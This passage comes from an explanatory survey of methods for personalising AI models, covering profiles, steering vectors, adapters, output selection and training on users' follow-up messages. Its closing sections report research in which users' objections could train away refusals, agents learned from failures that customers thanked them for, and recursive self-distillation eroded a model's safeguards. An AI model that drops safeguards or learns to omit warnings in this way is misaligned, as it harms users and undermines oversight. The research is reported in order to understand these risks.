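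Feng and colleagues also report that the method fixed nearly 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant. Because the set contained only failures, this result can't show how often the method would spoil answers that were already fine.

### Assistants that act unasked

Some assistants send reminders or suggestions without waiting for a request. The assistant then has no wording to interpret, and it must also use the user's preferences to decide whether to interrupt.

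Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, divide the relevant preferences into five categories:

- when the user welcomes interruptions
- which goals matter most, such as saving energy over convenience
- how much the assistant may do without permission, for example "Always ask before purchases over $50"
- how it should phrase things
- how its behaviour should change with place and activity

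An assistant should interrupt with a reminder only if the probability that it is welcome is greater than c / (b + c), where b is the benefit of a welcome reminder and c is the harm of an unwelcome one. At Maya's desk, the harm of an unwelcome reminder about her exam might be half the benefit of a welcome one, so the assistant needs to be more than 33% sure that she would welcome it. On the ward, the harm might be four times the benefit, which raises the threshold to 80%.

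The assistant starts with no evidence about a new user's preferences, and a few badly timed interruptions may lead the user to turn the feature off. Xuan and colleagues therefore first trained their assistant on simulated weeks in the lives of 1,000 personas played by language models. The assistant then adapted to each user on their own device, using simple feedback to shift the model's internal activations. In simulations, this worked about as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

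They also ran a study in which 34 people preferred the personalised assistant's responses more often than the comparison assistants'. The participants' satisfaction, trust and comfort rose over several sessions. But they were responding to scenarios, and people may tolerate an interruption more readily in a scenario than during a drug round.

### Scope, precedence and hard constraints

A profile can make these decisions easier if each entry records where it applies. If the entry is just "Likes bluntness", the assistant has to guess whether it applies to the family's letter, whereas "Likes blunt answers from the assistant; doesn't apply to messages she sends" makes clear that it doesn't. Few entries will start out this precise, but the assistant can narrow the scope when the user corrects it, or ask when a new kind of task comes up.

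The current request should outrank the profile, since it is newer and concerns the task at hand. If Maya asks for a salmon recipe but is still listed as vegetarian in her profile, the assistant should give her the recipe.

Allergies need separate treatment from other preferences. PrefEval includes a user with a seafood allergy who asks which Japanese dishes to try, and it counts recommending prawns as the same kind of error as sending someone who hates jazz to a jazz club, although only the allergy error could be fatal. A system shouldn't depend on similarity search to find the allergy, or on a model's judgement of whether it is relevant. It can keep such constraints in a short separate list and check every recipe, restaurant or order against them after drafting the answer. That also keeps the allergy out of the prompt when the user asks about something else.

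Even a hard constraint, such as a food allergy, applies only to food that the person who has it will eat. If someone with a seafood allergy asks for a prawn recipe, they may be cooking for guests, so the assistant should ask who will eat it before refusing or complying. Maya's vegetarianism is less clearly a hard constraint, because she can set it aside by asking for fish, but an agent that orders her lunch should treat it as one until she does.

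## Ways to make the response depend on the profile

Once the assistant has decided that "short answers at work" applies to Maya's question, the preference still has to change what the model writes. A language model uses its fixed weights to turn the prompt into long lists of numbers called activations, then uses these to compute a probability for each possible next token. A system can apply the preference by adding text to the prompt, shifting the activations, changing the weights, or choosing among the tokens or whole responses that the model produces.

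### Text in the prompt

The system can put the relevant lines of Maya's profile before her question, or add a few past exchanges she liked for the model to imitate. Neither method changes the model, so both work even when a developer can reach the model only through another company's servers. But the model has to read the extra text with every request, which takes time and leaves less room for the conversation.

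Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how often users would prefer responses personalised with a few lines of text. They modelled the tastes of people who vote on Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous responses from two language models. They then drew 100 simulated users from this preference model and turned each one's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as a preference for tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 100 prompts with each user's instructions and without any. According to the preference model, users would choose the response written for them over the one written without instructions 68% of the time. The average user would choose that same personalised response only 49% of the time, so the instructions suited the particular person rather than improving responses for everyone.

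The 68% isn't backed by new human votes. Links accounted for 42% of the improvement, and the preference model gives credit for a link whether or not it works. Without any credit for links, the figure would be 61%. Arena's data also can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in what one person wants, so some of the simulated users may differ from each other only as much as one person does from morning to evening.

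Prompting did much worse in an experiment with real people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset to return two years later and talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Another was a Llama model whose prompt contained the participant's demographic details and, in some cases, a summary of their earlier preferences. The other two were fine-tuned on PRISM ratings. After one response from each model, participants picked the prompted model 17.7% of the time, the ordinary one 22.0%, and one of the fine-tuned models the rest of the time.

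The main problem seems to have been length. The prompted model's first responses averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model, and participants favoured longer responses. After an adjustment for length, its disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. The content of the prompt also mattered, since age and occupation are a poor guide to how someone likes their questions answered. Participants gave an average rating of 52 out of 100 when the prompt held only demographic details and 59 when it included the summary.

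If a profile has too little effect on a model's responses, a developer can reword the profile or increase its influence. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) increases the influence with contrastive decoding, which amplifies the prompt's effect on the model's predictions. The developer sets the strength with one number and doesn't need to retrain the model.

### A direction added to the activations

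At each layer, a model represents each token by a hidden state, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. A steering vector is another such list, added to hidden states to shift what the model writes. Developers usually make one by comparing the hidden states for text with and without some trait, such as formality.

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, make one from a user's corrections instead. When Maya asks for something shorter, the model writes a second response, whose hidden states differ from those of the first. UPSHIFT averages such differences over her past sessions and adds the result when the model answers a new question:

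d(s) = h(s, after) − h(s, before)

v = [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(S)] / S

new activation = old activation + α × v

Here h(s, before) is the average hidden state over the first response in session s, and h(s, after) is the same average for the last response, which follows all of the user's feedback. S is the number of sessions, and α sets the strength. Wang and colleagues also tried using only the first token of each response, or only the response to the first follow-up message.

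Suppose a hidden state had just two numbers, one for length and one for medical detail. Maya's feedback moves it by (−1.2, 0.6) in one session and by (−0.8, −0.6) in another. The average change is (−1, 0). The changes in medical detail, which came from the particular questions, cancel out, and her preference for shorter answers remains.

Averaging can also cancel out a real preference, such as Maya's wish for short answers at work and long ones at her desk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a system using a single vector can't switch between conflicting preferences depending on the task.

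They first checked that a vector can carry a preference, using PrefEval, which tests whether a model still follows a preference after a long stretch of unrelated conversation. With α at 0.05, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 78.4% to 83.6% when it had to pick an answer and from 68.8% to 76.4% when it wrote one. Accuracy on both tasks was slightly lower with a higher α of 0.07. Since PrefEval gives the preference within the conversation, these results don't show that the method can learn from repeated corrections.

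To test that, Wang and colleagues simulated 40 users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each user held 60 conversations with the model, which never saw the profile. An LLM judge that saw the profile then compared responses on ten new topics per user. Wang and colleagues converted the judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, in which a 240-point lead corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. The best setting raised Qwen3-8B from 1364.0 to 1605.2 and Qwen3-32B from 1341.9 to 1591.8.

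They also reversed each user's vector. At the best setting, the judge rated the correct direction 240 points above the reversed one on the smaller model and 282 points above it on the larger. For five users, they also tried other users' vectors. Each user's own vector did better, but only by 32 to 105 points, or a win rate of 55% to 65%. The comparison is rough because these ratings come from separate tests, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from changes that most of the simulated users wanted. Testing random vectors would have helped to settle this. Wang and colleagues list random vectors and a test of general ability among their controls, but don't report results for either.

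Steering also works much better for some traits than others. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested vectors for 36 writing preferences on two small models. Bullet points, formal tone and step-by-step structure were among the easiest to produce, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest, perhaps because these two affect some parts of a text much more than others. Many vectors had a weaker effect when the task changed from answering short questions to writing summaries or emails.

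When Subbiah and colleagues applied two vectors at once, the average strength of the two traits fell by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the method of combination. The method with the smallest loss produced text that scored 56 out of 100 for coherence, below the researchers' threshold of 75. In the two results with coherence above 90, trait strength fell by 26 and 40 points. With four vectors, most methods produced text that no longer expressed the traits at all.

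*FleetPilot* (2026) keeps a dictionary of narrow directions rather than relying on one vector per user. It retrieves the directions that suit the request and also leaves the relevant text in the prompt. For Maya, the system could use a "brief" direction on the ward and a "detailed" one at her desk, provided that it has her location.

Better steering can match prompting on some tasks. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the best version intervened at every layer and varied its strength from token to token. It expressed personality traits better than prompting on all three models tested. But the simpler versions couldn't reproduce every kind of written instruction. A steering direction can make text more formal, but it is harder to see how one could convey "three sentences when I'm on shift".

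### Changed weights

An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model to change its behaviour. The usual type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter needs only 65,536 extra weights for that matrix.

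The most direct approach is to train a private adapter on each user's history. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) points out that this requires a separate training run for every user, which makes it hard to scale or to update quickly. Storage also grows with the number of users. In a comparison in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026), each private adapter had 4.19 million parameters. At four bytes each, that is about 17 megabytes per user, or 17 terabytes for a million users.

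Much of that storage is redundant. Sui and colleagues found that 32 directions from one group's adapters, 0.8% of the number possible, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other people's adapters. Random directions accounted for 0.8%. They therefore built LINEUP, which learns a shared bank of adapter parts, combines them according to the user's history and the request, and fits only eight numbers to each user. LINEUP beat private adapters and seven other baselines on all 12 measures across six tasks, including predicting a user's ratings. These tasks test whether a model can reproduce a person's judgements or writing, so they don't show whether it answers that person well.

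A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can personalise a model without separate training for each user. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads examples from a user and produces an adapter on the user's phone. Phones usually lack the memory to train an adapter for a model that only just fits on them, but they can run the hypernetwork once and then delete it. The adapter adds nothing to the prompt, so later answers arrive sooner than they would if the prompt included the examples.

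### One adapter per style

Another way to save storage is to train adapters for styles rather than for people. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained four on a model with 4 billion parameters. Two concern voice (warm or impersonal) and two concern depth (concise or thorough). Training repeats the following steps:

1. The adapter answers a request without seeing a description of its style.
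2. A larger model, the critic, reads the answer and the description. It writes what to change and what to keep, and states whether the answer needs changes at all.
3. The frozen base model acts as a teacher. Its prompt contains the request, the style description and the critic's comments, and it computes its own probability for each next token at every point in the adapter's answer.
4. Training moves the adapter's probabilities towards the teacher's.

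Suppose the concise adapter starts its answer with "Great question", and the critic objects to the preamble. Having read the objection, the teacher might give "Great" a probability of 2% where the adapter gave it 40%. The adapter learns from that difference, and the teacher never has to write a corrected answer. The loss is

loss = (1/N) × Σ g × KL(teacher ‖ adapter)

where the sum runs over all tokens in a batch of answers, N is the number of tokens, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The gate, g, is 0 for every token of an answer that the critic accepted and 1 otherwise, so training leaves good answers alone.

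A small classifier called a router then reads each request and predicts which styles the user wants. If it picks one, the system uses that adapter. If it picks a voice and a depth, the system mixes all four adapters, giving the chosen and the opposite style on each axis these weights:

chosen = 1/4 + λ/2

opposite = 1/4 − λ/2

The strength λ can differ between the axes. With λ at 0.8 on both, "warm" and "concise" each get a weight of 0.65, while "impersonal" and "thorough" each get −0.15, and the four weights sum to 1. The negative weights push the model away from the opposite styles. They also partly cancel changes that both adapters on an axis learned, leaving more of the difference between them. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues set λ to 1 for depth in all pairs. For voice, they set it to 1 in pairs with "concise" and 0.25 in pairs with "thorough".

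They tested the system on 499 requests that a language model had reworded to hint at a preference, such as "Keep it friendly and short, please!" They compared its answers with those of the base model, which was given a prompt describing the style the same router had chosen. An LLM judge preferred the system's answers 61.7% of the time, counting ties as half. Human judges favoured the system by a smaller margin, preferring the adapters in 43 of 96 sampled pairs, the prompt in 31 and neither in 22. That lead could be due to chance.

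Further comparisons tested the parts of the method:

- **Feedback.** Judges preferred the full method 59.6% of the time to a version whose teacher saw only the style description.
- **Learning from its own answers.** Against adapters that imitated complete answers written by the teacher, the rate was 54.4%.
- **The gate.** Against training on every answer, it was 60.9%, but the gate showed no benefit for requests that called only for a concise or a thorough answer. Each version had a single training run.
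- **Direction of the divergence.** Swapping teacher and adapter in the KL term gave slightly worse results overall, with a rate of 55% for the original, but better ones for purely concise requests.
- **Mixing.** On 100 requests for two styles, the signed mixture beat a prompt describing both styles 70% of the time, while a plain average of the two adapters managed 50% and their sum 39%. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers had chosen one of the strengths using half of these requests.

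On new requests, the mixture of the "warm" and "concise" adapters beat the warm adapter 89% of the time and the concise one 72% of the time. The mixture of "warm" and "thorough" did no better than the thorough adapter alone.

The router chose the right styles for 426 of the 499 requests. It did worse in a separate tutoring experiment, where simulated students switched without warning between wanting explanations and wanting questions. It reacted to the switch at the first opportunity in 40% of lessons and never reacted in 34%. It reads only the current request or conversation, so a developer would also have to give it Maya's stored profile and her circumstances.

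Fine-tuned models also did best in Kirk and colleagues' experiment with real people. One of them learned ten vectors for each participant, which were added to the start of the prompt and processed like words. Participants rated it 5.8 points higher than the ordinary model on a 100-point scale. But a model trained on everyone's ratings together, with no information about the user, scored 4.3 points higher than the ordinary model, so most of the benefit came from learning what people like in general. Eldagla and colleagues found the same with numerical profiles.

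### Choosing while writing

The system can also leave the model unchanged and choose among its outputs. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward r_u(x, y), which it can estimate from the user's past choices.

Fradkin and colleagues simulated choosing among ten responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The response that best suited the average user beat a single ordinary response 56% of the time, and the one that best suited the particular user beat it 61% of the time. Choosing among responses from ten different models raised the 61% to 65%, because different models suit different people. These figures assume that each user's tastes are known exactly. When the system had to estimate them from 40 choices, the 65% fell to 60%.

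Selection works only if the model writes a suitable draft. If one in ten of its drafts is short enough for Maya, ten drafts will include a suitable one 65% of the time, and reaching 90% takes 22 drafts. One line in the prompt asking for brevity would make nearly every draft short. The two methods also work well together. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, choosing among several models' ordinary and instructed responses won 77% of the time.

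Token-level methods intervene before the response is complete. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the usual rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(w × r)

Here r is the reward for the response so far with the candidate token added, and w sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the model assigns a 40% probability to a token that would end Maya's answer and 60% to one that would start another paragraph. If their rewards are 1 and 0, and w is 1, the chance of stopping rises to 64%. The formula resembles the ideal result of RLHF, with w in place of 1/β, but the system applies it one token at a time and doesn't need to train the policy.

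This is difficult because the system has to compute the reward repeatedly on unfinished text. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that ARGS, a method of this type, took an average of 14 seconds per prompt in tests.

*Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses no reward model. It gives one model two prompts, each describing a different preference. Under the first prompt, the model acts as a drafter and proposes a few tokens. Under the second, it acts as a judge and computes its own probability for each token. If the drafter gave a token probability q and the judge gives it p, the system always keeps the token when p is larger than q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the judge gives a higher probability than the drafter does. The two prompts then swap roles.

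Within one round of this procedure, only the judge's preference determines how often each token appears. Suppose the drafter gives two possible tokens 50% each, and the judge gives them 20% and 80%. The system keeps the first token in 40% of the cases where the drafter proposes it, so it appears 20% of the time, which matches the judge's probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that the result always matches the judge's probabilities. Any blend of the two preferences must therefore come from swapping roles, so that one preference governs a few tokens and the other governs the next few.

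Even so, Persona-judge usually beat a direct prompt with the same preferences. Its win rates ranged from 47% to 92% across nine models, two datasets and three preferences (creative, touching and vivid). However, LLM judges decided the winners, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. The average score also varied erratically with the number of tokens drafted per round, from 0.93 with four to 0.84 with five, so small differences between versions may be noise.

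### How the four compare

| | Prompt | Activations | Weights | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay per answer | Grows with the text added | Very small | Very small | Several responses, or extra work for each token |
| Stored for each user | Text | Usually thousands of numbers | Millions for a private adapter; few or none with shared ones | A few weights, or text |
| Can the user read it? | Yes | No | Not a private adapter; a style's name, yes | Text, yes; weights, only with labels |
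| Removing one preference | Delete a line | Recompute the vector without the sessions behind it | Retrain a private adapter, or stop selecting a style | Change a weight or delete a line |
| Several preferences at once | Add lines | Traits weaken from two vectors on | Works for some pairs | Add up rewards, if some draft satisfies them all |
| Effect on accuracy | Little in one simulation | Unknown for UPSHIFT; coherence can suffer | No significant loss in one set of tests | Depends on whether the reward counts accuracy |

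When Maya starts to eat fish, her old preference has to be removed. Editing one line of a written profile changes the next answer, whereas a private adapter trained on years of vegetarian recipes would keep favouring them until someone retrained it. Removing a preference from UPSHIFT is harder than editing a profile but easier than retraining an adapter. The system could drop old sessions and average the rest, but a session in which she rejected a chicken recipe may also be one in which she asked for shorter steps, and dropping it could weaken that preference too.

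There is little evidence on accuracy for any of the methods. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, changes in judged accuracy contributed little to the effect of the instructions. With Shen and colleagues' router and adapters, the model scored 93.0% on a set of school mathematics problems and 66.9% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 93.2% and 67.2% for the base model. Such averages could hide the errors that matter most to a particular user. For example, a model pushed to be brief may leave out a warning about a drug and still do well on mathematics. Selection may also favour a confident mistake over a hesitant correct answer if it uses a reward learned from someone's choices.

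### When a prompt is enough

Plain prompting should be the first choice when a user's preferences fit in a few sentences and the model is strong. The best direct evidence is Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, in which giving one model four instructions (68%) did about as well as picking from ten models' responses (65%) and generated a tenth as many responses. Prompting can also work when users can't put their tastes into words, because a system can estimate those tastes from their choices and write the instructions itself. With tastes estimated from 40 choices, the instructions kept 63% of the improvement they gave when the tastes were known exactly.

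The studies in which other methods beat prompting mostly used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may follow written preferences well enough to erase that advantage, but none of these studies compared all four approaches on a leading model from 2026. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-6 Astra has more trouble leaving a preference out than following it. Steering vectors and adapters wouldn't solve that problem, because the system would still have to decide when to switch them on.

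The other methods are more useful where prompting takes a lot of context or compute. Small models on phones have little room for long profiles and slow down when they read them, so adapters suit them better. A company that controls its own model and serves millions of people with a handful of common tastes could use one adapter for each style and share it among the people who prefer that style.

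## Learning from what users write next

When Maya asks for something shorter, the system can add a line to her profile. It can also train the model on her message, so that later answers are shorter without that line in the prompt. Shen and colleagues trained adapters on a critic model's comments about the adapters' answers. A user's follow-up message is often the same kind of comment, but from the person the answer was written for.

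Users' follow-up messages are hard to train on because they contain neither a score nor a corrected answer. A developer can have a language model label each one as praise or complaint, then train the assistant to make the preceding response more or less likely, but that ignores what the complaint was about. The developer can also have a model rewrite the response to suit the follow-up and train on the rewrite. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need labels or rewrites.

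### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

After the follow-up arrives, the model goes over its earlier response and computes two probabilities for each token. One is the probability given only the conversation up to that point. For the other, the prompt also contains the follow-up, with a note that this is a future message the model should use as a guide. The training signal for token i is the log of the ratio between them:

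A(i) = ln [π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)]

Here x is the conversation, y_i is the token and o is the follow-up. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely.

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation:

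| Token | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up | A | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 80% | 90% | +0.12 | Slightly stronger |
| , | 60% | 3% | −3.00 | Much weaker |
| water | 90% | 60% | −0.41 | Weaker |
| is | 95% | 95% | 0 | None |
| wet | 95% | 95% | 0 | None |
| . | 90% | 90% | 0 | None |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the model should have stopped. After "YES, water", the remaining tokens are highly predictable whether or not the model has seen the complaint. A thumbs-down on the whole response would penalise all six tokens, including the correct "YES".

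The method is a form of self-distillation. As with Shen and colleagues' adapters, a student learns to match a teacher's probabilities, but here the teacher is the same model with the follow-up in its prompt. The full loss is

loss = Σ KL(student ‖ teacher)

summed over the positions in the response. The teacher's probabilities stay fixed during each update, since otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore follow-ups. The experiments used a cheaper version that considers only the token actually written and weights its update by A(i). Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that both versions give the same update on average when the model wrote the response itself.

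They also computed A for 24 follow-ups with the model Qwen3-8B. A request to make an email more formal produced strongly negative values for words such as "Hey" and "Quick". When the user instead changed the subject and asked for a multiplication, the values were close to zero, so the model would have learned almost nothing. Some changes of subject produced slightly positive values, which would reward the earlier response a little. That would be a mistake if the user had given up on the earlier request.

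### Does this raise the user's hidden reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, their method increases the user's hidden reward r(x, y), meaning how satisfied the user really is with response y. The argument assumes that:

- The probability that a user writes follow-up o is proportional to how common that message is in general times e^r(x, y, o), where r(x, y, o) is the reward after sending it.
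- The reward of a response is the average of r(x, y, o) over the follow-ups the user might write.
- The model takes account of a follow-up by Bayes' rule, so π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) × p(o | x, y).

It follows that the log-ratio for the whole response, averaged over possible follow-ups, is

r(x, y) − ln Z(x, y)

where Z makes the probabilities of the follow-ups add up to 1. The trouble is that Z depends on the response. Suppose one response would leave the user better off than another by the same amount whatever they wrote next. Then r and ln Z are both higher by that amount, and the better response gets no credit for it.

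The assumption about Bayes' rule also conflicts with the YES or NO example. People complain about extra words mostly after wordy answers, so a strict Bayesian who saw the complaint would conclude that the answer was probably wordy and raise the probability of the comma. The model lowers that probability because it treats the complaint as an instruction. The paper describes its assumptions as idealised, and the case for the method depends on its results.

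### Results with real chats and simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues first trained on WildFeedback, the WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for signs of feedback. About 14,000 of these conversations included a follow-up, which gave about 50,000 interactions. The researchers then repeated the training with 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat. Older OpenAI models had written the responses in both sets, so Qwen3-8B was rescoring text from other models.

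| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before training | Selected chats | Random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (wins against a reference model, adjusted for length) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

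Chats selected for feedback produced modest gains on every test. Random chats helped less and slightly hurt performance on hard prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained only about one point on AlpacaEval.

Copying the logged responses can't explain the gains, because ordinary fine-tuning on them cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. But the experiments don't show how much of the gains depended on what each user wrote next. Training with follow-ups shuffled between conversations would have tested that.

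In one personalisation experiment, Qwen3-4B summarised texts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, an LLM judge preferred the trained model to the original over 85% of the time, and after 200, over 95% of the time. Each update used 16 interactions, so the model passed 85% after about three updates. It eventually matched or beat a copy of the original model whose prompt fully described the user's tastes.

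When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, such as avoiding emojis and leaving out filler praise, without losing the earlier ones.

These users gave ideal feedback, commenting briefly on every response and mentioning only the preferences under test. If Maya comments on style once every three days, she will take five months to make 50 comments. In the summarisation test, the same model also played the user and judged the results, with instructions to ignore factual accuracy. The users' preferences reversed only once. Maya's change twice a day, so a model that keeps updating could lag behind her, as a single moving average does.

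### Why another team found mostly noise

Liu and colleagues had less success with real chats. They asked a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to replace responses that users had complained about. It took the complaint into account for some replacements and used only the original request for others. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 replacements of each kind.

Using the complaints usually helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. With WildChat data, the model Vicuna scored 6.86 out of 10 after training on replacements that used the complaints and 6.38 after training on replacements that didn't. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them. Vicuna had scored 26.0 before this training, so learning from the complaints made it worse on WildBench.

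Kleine Buening and colleagues compared a trained model with the same model before training. Liu and colleagues used a harder test, asking whether complaints added anything to what a model could learn from GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers. Training on follow-ups could easily improve a model without adding anything beyond what it could learn from those answers.

A bad follow-up also affects the training methods differently. If a complaint is vague or mistaken, the rewrite may be poor throughout, and fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate all of it. Rescoring changes only the tokens whose probabilities the follow-up affects. Liu and colleagues also had noisier data, since only 61% of the messages their automatic detector labelled as feedback in fully annotated conversations were feedback.

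The judges may account for some of the disappointing results. In the repair experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, which used cases from real chats, the larger of two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the user's feedback and 70% without it. In the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, an LLM judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time. However, the selection of these cases relied on the automatic judge that had agreed only weakly with human annotators.

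Judging is even harder when requests are personal. A judge given only a request for a pasta recipe has no basis for ranking a vegan one higher. In one dataset, Liu and colleagues' reward model favoured the replacement based on the user's complaint 19% of the time when it was given only the original request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. A follow-up that is noise for a model serving everyone may therefore be what a personal assistant needs.

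*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports a comparison similar to Liu and colleagues', with better results for feedback. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its own unsatisfactory responses using users' follow-up messages. They then trained it to prefer each rewrite to the original, with a written summary of the user's preferences in the prompt. In tests with such summaries, an LLM judge simulating the user preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 54.9% of the time, compared with 47.3% for a model trained on rewrites made without the follow-ups.

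For each request without a follow-up, Jin and colleagues generated 64 responses, and a reward model used the user's summary to pick the best and worst for training. Ten people preferred the results of both methods to the original Llama model's answers in 73% to 74% of comparisons. Training also worked better with data from 1,268 people than with the same amount from ten.

But Jin and colleagues also found that the feedback was noisy. Without quality filtering, training on rewrites improved results by only 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on standard benchmarks, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 with filtering. Reward models did the filtering, so part of the improvement may reflect what those models score highly rather than what users prefer.

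### Keeping the lesson in words as well

Plain self-distillation doesn't show which preferences a model has learned. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with HypReflect, which combines training with a written profile of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. For Maya, one guess might be "wants short answers at work", with a confidence of 4.

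HypReflect works in four steps:

1. It divides the history into chunks and writes a separate set of guesses from each.
2. It compares up to five sets at a time, merging those that agree and revising those that later evidence contradicts.
3. It puts the resulting profile in both the student's and the teacher's prompts. Only the teacher also sees the next user message.
4. It trains the student to match the teacher, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method.

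Comparing separate sets reduces the risk that one bad update spoils the whole profile. In a test with simulated feedback about writing style, Qwen3.5-4B had an 88.9% win rate over the untrained model with HypReflect, compared with 84.5% with plain self-distillation. For Gemma4-4B, HypReflect did slightly worse than plain self-distillation, at 86.3% compared with 87.0%. Adding written summaries of the conversations beat plain self-distillation in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks.

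Another test, in which the model predicted a user's choice of flight from that user's earlier choices, helps separate the effect of the written guesses from that of the trained weights. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B was right 41.7% of the time, and 46.8% with guesses it had written itself. After HypReflect's training, it was right 76.0% of the time. When Hwang and colleagues gave the trained model's guesses to the untrained one, it reached 53.6%.

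Most of the improvement therefore stayed in the weights, but much of it was probably a general skill at using evidence about people. In a test based on long conversations, the trained 9-billion-parameter model did as well with users it had never trained on (a 68.1% win rate) as with familiar ones (67.7%). That suggests a sensible division, with the skill of using a profile in the weights and the facts about Maya in the text.

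### When the lesson is in the weights

If Maya's preferences exist only in the weights, she can't read them. The token scores show what one message would teach the model during training, but not what remains after thousands of updates. Deleting the message doesn't undo its effect on the weights. To remove the effect exactly, the company would have to restore an earlier copy of the weights and repeat the later training without her message. Maya may be able to change the answers by teaching the model the opposite preference, as in the reversal test, but she would have to keep correcting it.

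If users share the model's weights, what it learns from one user also changes its responses to others. Many follow-ups are unsuitable for this kind of training, since about half of the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined contained nothing that applied to everyone. A private adapter for each user would limit the effect to that user, but would need the extra storage already described. The company could also erase everything an adapter had learned from its user, but not one preference by itself.

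Errors can also build up. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes personal agents that learn continuously from repeated requests and corrections, so each update affects the behaviour that users respond to next. *Learning through Discernment* tested a related setup, training a very small shopping agent every night on attempts that a judge had accepted. In one version, the judge read simulated users' reactions and sometimes mistook polite thanks for approval. Three of the five agents, each trained on one to three of these mistakes, collapsed after the first night.

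A stricter judge kept four of five agents close to the best possible result for two weeks, but their performance then declined because they had too few good examples to learn from. In a customer service test where customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed the task, 80% of the examples it learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. Larger models may be less fragile, and this agent learned by imitating whole attempts rather than by rescoring tokens, but both methods are limited by what users can report. Maya can see that an answer is too long, but if she misses an omitted drug interaction and thanks the model, it may learn to omit it again.

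A persistent user can also train out safeguards. If someone objects every time the model refuses a harmful request, each objection may make the refusal look like a mistake in hindsight, and repeated updates could make the model less likely to refuse. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from hostile feedback.

A model's safeguards can weaken without an attack. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained a model on its own responses to harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. Simulated users accepted and even praised these refusals, but the model still became more willing to comply with other harmful requests. In a simpler version of the experiment that used the same harmless comment every time,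 the effect was stronger in larger models.

The researchers suspect that small changes to the first few words of a response grow over successive rounds, but they haven't established the cause. They reported results from the stage of training with the most harmful behaviour, excluding models that had begun to produce nonsense, so the results show what can happen rather than what usually happens. Randomly chosen harmless requests didn't have this effect, although some specially selected ones did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using their selection method in reverse, as a rough filter for risky training data.

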